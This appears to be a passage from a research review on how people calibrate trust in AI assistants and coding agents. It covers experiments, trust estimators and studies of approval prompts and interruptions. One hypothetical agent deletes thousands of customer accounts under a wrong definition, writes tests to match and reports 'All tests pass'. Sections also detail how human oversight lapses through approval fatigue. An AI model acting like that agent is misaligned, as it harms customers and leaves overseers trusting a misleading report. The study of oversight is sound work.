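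Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% without highlighting). Scores for each reasoning step did not change how often people agreed. But people who saw the scores clicked on the model's links for only 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and ran fewer web searches. Perhaps the display looked so thorough that people felt less need to check. None of the three formats made people's answers significantly more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models are often overconfident, so the scores may have been unreliable.

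Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations and sources have different effects. They gave 308 people a model's answers to eight factual questions, half of which it had answered correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Most people in a pilot had got the questions wrong, so without an explanation or sources, participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones.

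The last column of the table shows projected results for a model that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would still treat right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Users' accuracy, model right 50% of the time | Users' accuracy, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
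| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as an intervention should. But sources alone are the best choice only when the model is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding an explanation gives better results, because the extra right answers people accept outnumber the extra wrong ones. Kim and colleagues make the same point about models that are much more accurate than their users.

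Sources help most when people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but ignored them. Some of this difference may come from differences between people who click and people who don't. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites work showing that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support the answer.

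People also noticed some contradictions. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave the populations as 213 million out of 430 million. Participants accepted 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and still accepted 70% of those with inconsistent ones. An assistant could highlight such contradictions automatically, whatever the user's level of trust, though better models will presumably make them less often.

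People find a consistent explanation for a wrong answer much harder to resist. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers from a language model, 30 of which were wrong but came with persuasive explanations. When people relied on the explanation, they rated wrong answers 4.53 out of 7 and right ones 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, the ratings were 4.47 and 5.76. On the hardest questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones.

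This counts against using supporting explanations in ordinary conversation. If a sceptical user doesn't know enough to judge an answer, the explanation could lead them to drop a justified doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants had usually formed their own opinion about the school science question or diagnosis, so they could compare the explanation with it.

Fan and colleagues also found that trust in each answer depended on that answer and hardly at all on whether the previous one had been right. If chatbot users behave like this, the trust they report after one answer will only weakly predict how much they rely on the next. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, earlier trust did predict later reliance, perhaps because participants rated the aid as a whole and kept learning how well it had done.

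### When a pause does more harm than good

The effect of a model's accuracy is easiest to see with a pause, because a pause adds no information. When the user and the assistant disagree on a two-option question, one of them must be right, so rejecting the assistant's advice gives the user the right answer only if the advice was wrong.

Suppose a pause makes highly trusting users reject 14 percentage points more of the assistant's wrong advice and 5 points more of its right advice. (The 14 is the fall in over-reliance that counter-explanations, rather than pauses, produced in the Llama test, and the 5 is invented.) If the assistant is right in a share *q* of its disagreements with users, the pause changes their accuracy in those cases by 14(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 14 − 19*q* points.

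The table applies this to 100 disagreements. Its second column gives the overall accuracy the assistant would need if its users were right 67% of the time on their own, like the people in the science task, and if the users and the assistant made errors independently.

| Assistant right in disagreements | Assistant's overall accuracy | Errors the pause prevents | Errors the pause causes | Net change in right answers |
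|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 5.6 | 3.0 | +2.6 |
| 74% | 85% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.8 | 4.0 | −1.2 |
| 95% | 97% | 0.7 | 4.75 | −4.05 |

The same pause that raises accuracy by 2.6 points with a mediocre assistant lowers it by about 4 points with an excellent one. People are no worse at judging the excellent assistant's advice, but much less of it is wrong, so they have far fewer errors to catch and much more correct advice to reject by mistake.

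To break even, a pause must raise the rejection rate for wrong advice at least *q*/(1 − *q*) times as much as it raises the rejection rate for right advice, where *q* is the share of the model's advice that is right. That ratio is 1.5 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. As models improve, an intervention therefore has to become far more selective to avoid doing harm, while the remaining errors probably become harder to recognise.

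The effect of a pause depends on how accurate the assistant is compared with the particular user. If an expert is right 90% of the time alone, the 97% assistant would be right in about 81% of their disagreements, so the pause would lower the expert's accuracy by only about 1.4 points. With the 85% assistant, the expert would be right more often than the assistant when they disagreed, and the pause would raise the expert's accuracy by almost 7 points. A policy of pausing whenever trust exceeds 8 doesn't account for whether the user is an expert or a layperson.

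The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. In medicine, acting on a wrong recommendation may do more harm than ignoring a right one. With the 95% figure, the pause would still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting right advice, not counting the time people spend waiting.

Interventions at low trust become more valuable as models improve. In the Llama test, under-reliance fell by about 21 points. Even if a supporting explanation also made people accept wrong advice 21 points more often, it would raise accuracy on two-option disagreements by about 4 points when the assistant was right in 60% of them, and by about 19 points when it was right in 95%. But when the assistant is usually right, nearly anything that persuaded sceptics to accept more advice would help, including a plain statement of its track record shown to every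 user.

For highly trusting users, doubt about the particular answer would be a better trigger. An assistant might, for example, be right in 95 of 100 disagreements and able to pick out ten in which it is right only six times. Pausing on those ten would gain about a quarter of a right answer on average, while pausing on all 100 would lose about four. The gain is tiny, and it assumes that the assistant can flag four of its five errors. A trust estimate could still refine the rule by skipping the pause for users who were going to check the answer anyway.

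## Whether an assistant can tell how much its user trusts it

An intervention triggered by a user's trust works only if the assistant can tell how much the user trusts it. For example, an assistant can skip a pause for users who would check the answer anyway only if it can identify those users. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants rated their trust, but chatbot users rarely do, so an assistant would have to infer it from what they write and do.

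### Why a takeover is easier to interpret than a reply

A person working with Chen and colleagues' robot can pick up the wine glass themselves or leave it to the robot. Either choice is clear, because it concerns one object and both partners know the penalty for breaking it. Someone who leaves it to the robot accepts a known risk. A single choice about the glass was therefore strong evidence of how much the person trusted the robot, while a choice about a bottle was weak evidence.

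Most chat replies are more like the bottle, and the assistant usually doesn't know what is at stake. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible may be writing a quiz or cooking dinner. Either person could send the same "thanks" in reply, though only the cook is about to take a risk.

| What the user does | What it may show about trust | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on without comment | They believe the answer | They checked it elsewhere, are in a hurry, have nobody else to ask, or don't care much about this point |
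| Asks "Are you sure?" or asks for a source | They doubt the answer | They check everything out of routine, or need a source to cite |
| Disputes the answer | They no longer trust the assistant | They know this subject well but trust the assistant on others |
| Rewords the request | They think the answer was poor | Their first request was unclear, or they want a different length or tone |
| Stops writing | They are satisfied, or have given up | Something interrupted them, or they have gone to act on the answer |

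The trust score in Ding and colleagues' chatbot depended mainly on acceptance, so it would have counted everyone in the first row as trusting. People who approve an AI agent's actions out of habit create the same problem.

Robot experiments have some of this ambiguity too. Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, used people's decisions to assign tasks to a robot as one sign of trust, but noted that personal preference might also affect those decisions. For example, someone who likes stacking boxes may keep that task even if they trust the robot to do it.

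Real conversations also contain few of the more informative replies. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* covers 368,644 replies to answers that the user could have questioned. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies and carried on without doing so in the rest.

A user carrying on after an answer is only weak evidence of trust. Suppose, for illustration, that trusting users carry on after 80% of answers and sceptical users after 60%. An equal mix of the two would carry on 70% of the time, close to the real figure of 71%. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability that the user is trusting, one such reply raises it to 57%. Reaching 95% would take ten in a row, whereas Chen and colleagues' robot could reach it when its partner left it the glass once. Conversations in the study's two collections averaged 6.9 and 3.3 replies. An assistant that remembers earlier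 conversations would have more replies to learn from, but they would come from different tasks.

Checks and challenges also cluster in particular conversations, perhaps because of the subject rather than the user. One challenge seemed to make another more likely at the next turn, but this pattern was much weaker after accounting for differences between conversations. A challenge may therefore show only that the user questions a lot in that conversation, not that their trust has just fallen. When people were looking for information, refusals were also more closely associated with challenges than with checks, and a user who argues with a refusal may be annoyed rather than doubtful.

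The study left out answers that got no reply, which would be about one answer in six if each of its 98,007 conversations ended with an answer. The final answer may often be the one the user acts on, so trust may matter most for the answers that give the assistant the least evidence of it.

### Predicting trust from right and wrong answers

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a decision aid could predict users' trust ratings from the interaction. They used 45 sessions of 30 questions to develop five estimators and another 30 sessions to test them.

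One of the estimators is a smoothing rule. Its trust estimate, τ, starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. After each question, the rule moves τ part of the way towards 1 if the aid was right, or towards −1 if it was wrong:

new τ = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old τ

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *r* determines how much the latest answer counts. With *r* = 0.2, an aid that is right, right and then wrong produces these estimates:

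- After the first right answer, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.
- After the second, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.
- After the wrong answer, 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.088.

The error removes more than either success added because, as in Chen and colleagues' model, a failure has more effect when trust is high.

A second version multiplies each outcome by the aid's stated confidence. If τ is 0.6, a right answer given with 50% confidence lowers τ to 0.58. This fits the behaviour of players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study, who bet less after hesitant right answers, but this version predicted the trust ratings no better than the simple rule.

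| What the estimator uses | Correlation with trust ratings | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| The aid's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Smoothed outcomes | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| Smoothed outcomes, weighted by confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| A trained model of how trust changes after each question | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

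All these figures come from the test sessions. At the highest correlation, 0.509, the trained model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings (0.509² ≈ 0.26).

F1 measures how well an estimator identifies a particular kind of moment, such as when the user's trust is high. It combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged moments that are high-trust, with recall (*R*), the share of high-trust moments that are flagged. The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect estimator scores 1.

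An estimator with precision and recall of 50% would have an F1 of 0.5, about the best that any of the five achieved. If 200 of the 900 test questions came at moments of high trust, it would flag 200 moments, be wrong about 100 of them, and miss 100 high-trust ones. If an aid used it to decide when to give reasons for doubt, half of those reasons would go to people who didn't need them. If a third of all moments were high-trust, an aid could also score 0.5 without an estimator, by treating every moment as high-trust.

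The first four estimators also require information about which answers were right. An assistant in ordinary conversation usually lacks that information, and without it can't carry out the first step of the smoothing rule.

Even a complete record of right and wrong answers might be the wrong input, because users react to the errors they notice. For an assistant that is right 70% of the time, the smoothing rule's estimate of trust would settle around 0.4. But the user in the earlier example notices one error in five, so the assistant seems to them to be right 94% of the time. If their trust followed the smoothing rule, it would settle around 0.88, and an estimate based on the complete record would be far too low.

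Three of the estimators, the five-question rule and both smoothing rules, also ignore differences between people. They give the same estimate for any two users who have seen the same sequence of right and wrong answers, given with the same confidence, so they predict how much a typical user would trust the aid after that record. Li (2023), in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, found that people's trust diverged when they used unreliable automation, and a rule based only on the system's record can't detect such differences.

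Supporters of the transfer view could reply that these estimators were too simple. Chen and colleagues' robot updated its estimate of its partner's trust using the partner's choices as well as its own results, and Srinivasan and Thomason expect that better features would help. Better features seem likely to help with decision aids, where the user visibly keeps or changes an answer. In conversation, the closest equivalents to those choices are the ambiguous replies described above.

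### Inferring trust from words and voices

Users can accept an answer with "Fine, I suppose" or "Brilliant, that's exactly it", so their wording may reveal more than whether they accept it. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training or prompting language models to estimate trust from the conversation so far. No test published in 2026 appears to compare such estimates from chat text with users' own reports of their trust.

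Earlier research on spoken conversation suggests that an assistant might be able to tell how much its user trusts it. Li measured people's trust 12 times on a scale from 1 to 7, then trained models to predict the score from what people said to an AI system and how they said it. The most useful features included the emotional tone of the words and several properties of the voice. Li concludes that conversation can be used to measure trust unobtrusively in real time.

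But the study compared a reliable system with an unreliable one. A model trained on such data may partly learn to recognise how people talk to a system that keeps failing, so it would be less useful when users don't notice the failures. Typed messages also lack the vocal cues.

Human listeners judge a speaker's trust poorly even when they can hear the voice. *Trust-UBA* (2020) describes recordings in Argentine Spanish for which researchers led speakers to have more or less trust in a conversational system's skills. Preliminary results suggested that speech varied with trust, but expert listeners who judged the speakers' trust from the recordings agreed with one another very little.

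A language model can assess a user differently each time it processes the same conversation. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three language models that can process audio each assess the same call-centre conversations several times, on a wide range of measures of the user's state. Only 31 of the 213 measures met the researchers' criteria for reliability. Some were stable when averaged but varied too much to use as individual scores.

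A trust-adaptive assistant needs the individual score because it has to decide whether to intervene now. If the same message produces a trust estimate of 9 on one run and 7 on the next, whether the user gets a warning depends on chance. Krzemińska and colleagues think the unstable measures could still be useful afterwards, for studying which kinds of interaction go with higher satisfaction or trust. A company might learn this way that a redesign had raised its users' average trust, but not which users trusted the assistant too much.

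Newer models may give steadier scores than the ones in this study, which date from 2024 and 2025. But a steady score can still be wrong. For example, a model that rated every user's trust as 7 would be perfectly repeatable, but its scores wouldn't show which users trusted it more.

### One trust level or many

These estimators all produce a single number, but a user's trust in an assistant can differ between tasks. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey and interview study of university students, a postgraduate in biomedical AI trusted ChatGPT with basic tasks such as correcting grammar, but was less confident in it for complex tasks involving references.

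Suppose a user's trust is 9 out of 10 for grammar and 3 for references. If the assistant averages the two, it gets 6. Srinivasan and Thomason's aid intervened only when trust was below 5 or above 8, so it would do nothing for either task. Even an accurate average can therefore miss both the high and the low trust that the system is meant to detect.

Measuring trust as a single number would be less of a problem if trust in one task predicted trust in another. It did in robot experiments by Soh and colleagues, as summarised by Law and colleagues. People who had seen a robot perform one task gave similar trust ratings for similar tasks, and seeing it succeed also made them trust it with easier ones. All the tasks took place in the same surroundings.

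Law and colleagues tested whether trust also carries over to new surroundings. In their first study, 26 people spent three minutes on a virtual spaceship, commanding a robot to repair damaged tubes. They then moved to a virtual warehouse. For each of ten tasks, such as fixing broken equipment or welcoming delivery people, they rated the robot's capability and their trust in it, then chose whether to assign it the task. Another 25 people saw only the warehouse.

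The researchers expected the first group to trust the robot more, especially with tasks like those they had seen it do, but the results didn't support this. In a second study, a faulty robot on the spaceship was expected to lower people's ratings in the warehouse, but it didn't. In a third, individual judgements varied too much to show a systematic pattern. Law and colleagues conclude that whether trust carries over depends only on the individual's background and judgement. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, since groups of about 25 could easily miss a moderate effect and three minutes of repairs may not change many minds. But the results suggest that a developer can't assume trust in one setting will carry over to another.

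Research on language models gives more reason to think an assistant could predict its user's trust. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) draws on 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise after seeing what a language model gets right or wrong. Standard language-processing methods could predict these generalisations. After answering an algebra question correctly, an assistant might therefore be able to predict how much more its user will trust it with geometry, but it would still need to know that the user had recognised the algebra answer as right.

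People's generalisations may also be consistently mistaken. Vafa and colleagues found that when errors have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them, because people's expectations don't match the models' strengths. A user's overall trust could therefore match a model's average accuracy even if they trust it with the wrong questions.

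Trust also depends on the kind of question. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations. Students mostly chose AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones. An assistant that estimates a user's trust from their factual questions may therefore misjudge it when they ask whether to take revenge on a colleague.

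An assistant could keep separate estimates of the user's trust for grammar, references, law and so on. Narrower categories would make each estimate more relevant but leave fewer replies to base it on, and the example above needed ten replies for one estimate. If Fan and colleagues are right that trust in an answer depends mostly on that answer, even narrow categories will miss much of the variation in trust.

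### Known predictors of trust

An assistant could instead start from general knowledge about what makes people trust such systems, which works fairly well for robots. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes a 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that trust depended mainly on the robot's characteristics and little on the person or the surroundings. If that is right, a designer who knows how well the robot performs knows much of what determines trust in it.

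*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no physical form. It found that characteristics of the person, the system and the context all predicted trust, including some unrelated to how well the system performed.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas report that, in this meta-analysis, the known predictors had their smallest effects for chatbots. That would make a chatbot user's trust especially hard to predict from general knowledge. But the abstract of the meta-analysis doesn't mention this result, so the claim rests on a second-hand account. The meta-analysis also first appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the chatbots it covered were much more limited than today's.

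Trust predictors developed for robots might work less well for chatbots, partly because a chatbot's manner affects trust. In an experiment with 115 people and more than 2,000 interactions, researchers varied how warm, competent and empathetic a chatbot was. Competence, warmth and cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of the user's point of view) all predicted trust, and the effects were stronger on personal topics, such as relationships. A developer could therefore raise users' trust by making an assistant friendlier, without changing its accuracy, and an estimator that only counted right and wrong answers would miss the change.

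*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) similarly argues from psychology that models of trust in industrial automation may be insufficient for chatbots. Chatbots give advice where people used to rely on human judgement, so they may trigger biases that factory machines do not. Users may assume that a chatbot is right because it sounds knowledgeable, or that it is competent in general because it writes fluently. An assistant could in principle include its own tone and fluency in its trust estimate, but it would first need data on how strongly these affect different users.

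Some characteristics of users predict trust too. The students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* trusted ChatGPT more if they used it often, and if they had a limited or uncertain understanding of language models. An assistant can observe how often someone uses it and perhaps guess how much they understand, but it can't observe everything relevant. In Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas's study, students who put less trust in priests, peers and other adults were more likely to choose AI, so their choice reflected how much they trusted the alternatives as well as the AI.

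### What trust ratings measure

Researchers usually check a trust estimate against users' answers to questions about their trust, so the estimate can be only as good as those questions. *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) reviewed 40 articles and found that they defined and measured trust inconsistently. An estimator that predicts one study's measure may therefore fail to predict another's.

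The most widely used trust questionnaire dates from 2000 and concerns automation in general. Researchers often adapt it by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". It has seven statements about trust and five about distrust, originally treated as opposite ends of one scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single scale fitted their answers poorly, but separate scales for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

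A user who rates their trust at 3 out of 10 may have no particular reason to believe the assistant, or may actively suspect it of misleading them. The difference matters for interventions at low trust, because a supporting explanation might persuade the first user, but the second might see it as another attempt to mislead them. A single rating can't distinguish the two, and Scharowski and colleagues note that single questions are generally less suitable for measuring something complex.

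Newer questionnaires for language models divide trust in other ways. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed one from surveys of about 3,000 people in China and the United States. Its four parts cover emotional trust, trust in the system's competence, belief in its good intentions and honesty, and perceived risk. The researchers also sorted users into six groups with different combinations of these. Someone might think an assistant is highly competent but doubt its intentions, and giving that person reasons to doubt one answer would do little to address that concern.

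De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, divided trust into two parts, closeness and reliance. They measured reliance by what people report about themselves, not by what they do. In their sample of 1,000 US residents, the statistics didn't clearly favour two parts over one, and the researchers chose two partly on theoretical grounds. In an early version of the questionnaire, the two parts had a correlation of 0.77. People who score high on one usually score high on the other, so a single number may capture much of what matters about trust, if not all of it.

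One of their statements, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine," also shows how easily a question can mislead. The researchers intended it to express caution, but people who agreed with it also tended to agree with the statements expressing trust, perhaps because they responded mainly to its first half. Or they may have meant both, since a person can trust an assistant and still insist on making the final decision.

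### Asking users directly

Simple ratings have faults, but in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments they were enough to trigger interventions that seemed to help. So there is some support for the transfer view's prediction that an assistant can find out how much its user trusts it "by asking", but little so far for its proponents' hope that an assistant can infer trust from ordinary chat.

Asking users to rate their trust after every answer would soon annoy them, and a rating from last week may not apply to today's task. An assistant could ask rarely, and about one kind of task at a time. It could also let users set a preference, such as always seeing reasons for doubt about medical answers.

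Users may also change how they write if they know that a system is analysing them. Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted their style. Asking users directly doesn't avoid this problem entirely, since they may give the answer that makes them look sensible, but at least they know what they are telling the system.

For some interventions, asking what the user will do is more useful than asking about trust. Whether an assistant should skip a pause depends on whether the user will check the answer, and it could ask, "Are you going to check this before you use it?" Some people who say yes won't check. But the question concerns one answer and one decision, so a reply to it is more like a choice about the wine glass than anything else a user is likely to type.

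## Whether people supervise AI agents as they supervise robots

AI agents with approval prompts already ask their users about one decision at a time. A developer using a coding agent is therefore in much the same position as the person across the table from Chen and colleagues' robot arm, since both watch a system act and can stop it. If developers also supervise agents the way people supervised the robot, their refusals and interruptions should be as good a guide to trust as takeovers were in the robot study.

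### One task from plan to report

People have much more to supervise with an agent than with a robot. For example, a developer at a coffee company might ask an agent to delete customer accounts that have been inactive for two years, by which they mean accounts with no logins and no orders. If the agent took "inactive" to mean only no logins, it would also delete the accounts of subscribers who get coffee every month and never need to log in.

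| Stage | What the developer sees | Whether the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A few lines, starting with "find accounts with no login for two years" | Yes, if the developer thinks of the subscribers |
| Approval prompts | Requests to read files, query the database and run a script | Barely, because the prompt names the script but not the accounts |
| Work in progress | Scrolling output, including a count of 4,300 accounts | Only if the developer expected far fewer |
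| Tests | All of them pass | No, because the agent wrote them using its own definition |
| Final report | "Deleted 4,300 inactive accounts. All tests pass." | No |
| Outcome | Subscribers ask where their coffee is | Yes, weeks later |

The robot's partner has one chance to stop the arm and sees the result a moment later. The developer has several chances to stop the agent, but the mistake is easiest to spot in the plan, before the agent acts, and very hard to spot after that.

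Real developers supervise agents at similar stages. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

The developers rarely watched agents work. They split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly, so they could wait for the output. Correcting an agent partway through a task didn't work well. One developer found that new instructions failed to get the agent back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. In the robot experiments, by contrast, people did nearly all their supervising while the robot was working.

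### Why interruptions rise with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Interruptions rose too. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

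In the robot models, people who trust the robot more take over less, so people who give it more freedom should also interrupt it less. People can give an agent more freedom and still interrupt it more, because there is more than one way to stop it. The robot's partner could refuse an action only by taking over. A new Claude Code user can refuse an action at the prompt, before anything happens, and so has little need to interrupt, while someone who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt.

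If new and experienced users each accounted for half of all turns, experienced users would account for 64% of the interrupted turns (9 ÷ 14). They are also more likely to let the agent act without asking for approval. An agent that treated interruptions as a sign of distrust and asked for more approvals would bring back the prompts that many of these users had chosen to turn off.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with trust. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in another 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed what they wanted.

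Anthropic takes the rise as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. It also mentions that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The experienced users are also unusual, because the figures cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before that.

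The rise is also small in absolute terms. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't step in much more often than new ones. Even at 9%, users let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption.

One of Anthropic's figures does fit the robot pattern. Among the company's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So interruptions may fall as an agent improves and rise as its user gains experience. A system that only counted interruptions couldn't separate these two effects.

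Many of the takeovers by people at the table involved the glass, where a failure would be most serious. It is less clear that people supervise AI agents most closely when the stakes are highest. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. But complexity is not the same as risk, and Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

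### Habit or justified trust

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accept 97% of approval prompts. This could be habit or good judgement. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions.

The company therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

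It helps to compare these rates with the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, would stop 3% of dangerous commands. At 17%, some testers were clearly reading what they approved. At 5%, the group was doing little better than chance. (This is only a rough comparison, since the testers may have refused harmless prompts at a different rate from ordinary users.)

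Growing trust could explain why people stopped checking commands before approving them, though even justified trust can't excuse approving a plainly dangerous one. In the robot models, each success adds to trust, and 50 harmless prompts look like 50 successes. Habit would produce the same decline in attention, because people stop reading a message that has never mattered, whatever they think of the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

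Anthropic reported no trust ratings from the testers, so the figures can't show which explanation is right. A trust-adaptive agent would need that information, because reasons for doubt might help someone who trusts the agent too much, but someone who has stopped reading would skip them.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The stakes were low, as they were for the bottles in the table-clearing game. Some testers would probably have refused the same command at work. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

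The fall from 17% to 5% may partly be a selection effect, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random. The company had an interest in the result, because its post announces that an automatic check will replace most approval prompts, and evidence that people approve poorly supports that change.

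Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, 13 times the rate for single actions. A plan comes before the work and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. To judge a single action, the user has to predict what a command will do. But rejecting a plan isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, since reading it may give the user a better idea.

Many users have also stopped making these decisions one by one. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. The robot's partner made a new choice for every object, but a developer who writes such a rule decides once for all later commands of that kind. Those commands then give an adaptive agent no further information about the developer's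 trust.

### Plans that look right

Rejecting plans is useful only if people reject the bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do this, using an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. For each of six everyday tasks, the agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step in a simulation. The plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

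The researchers randomly assigned 248 online participants to four groups. Two groups could edit the plan and two could not. Within each pair, one group approved or corrected every step, and the other let the agent run by itself. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted the execution.

He and colleagues expected involvement to improve trust calibration, but it didn't. In every group, trust in the plan matched the plan's quality about half the time, and trust in the execution matched the actual result about 65% of the time.

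The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plan. The figures for trust combine the two groups.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results, agent alone | Correct results, person approving each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% |
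| Change an alarm | Sound | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Book flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The tutorial explained this rule, but the plan would have looked fine to anyone who had forgotten it.

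Even a correct assessment of the plan would not have been enough to tell people whether to trust the agent. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. Approving each step helped people catch this, though more than three-quarters still ended up with the wrong result. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so it wasn't foolish to trust it.

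Involving people sometimes made the results worse. The alarm plan was already correct, but people who could edit it got the right result about 79% of the time, compared with 92% for people who couldn't. Changing a correct plan is the same mistake as taking the glass from a robot that would have cleared it safely.

Today's models plan far better than GPT-3.5-turbo, and nobody's money was at risk in the simulation. But better models presumably also write more convincing plans, and their remaining mistakes may be more like the one about inactive accounts, where every line makes sense but the definition is wrong.

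Developers may have the same problem that arose in the trip task. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent went on to do. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and otherwise ignored what happened "in between".

### What developers say they check

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, when agents were far more capable than the one in He and colleagues' experiment. They asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind.

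Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving an action differs from reviewing existing code because it requires predicting the action's effects, some of which may never appear in the code.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy generally checked their actions less. The researchers compared autonomy in each of 11 development activities with unchecked approval of each of the seven kinds of action, and found a significant positive correlation in 48 of the 77 pairs. Similarly, Zahedi and colleagues found that people watched a robot less as their trust in it grew.

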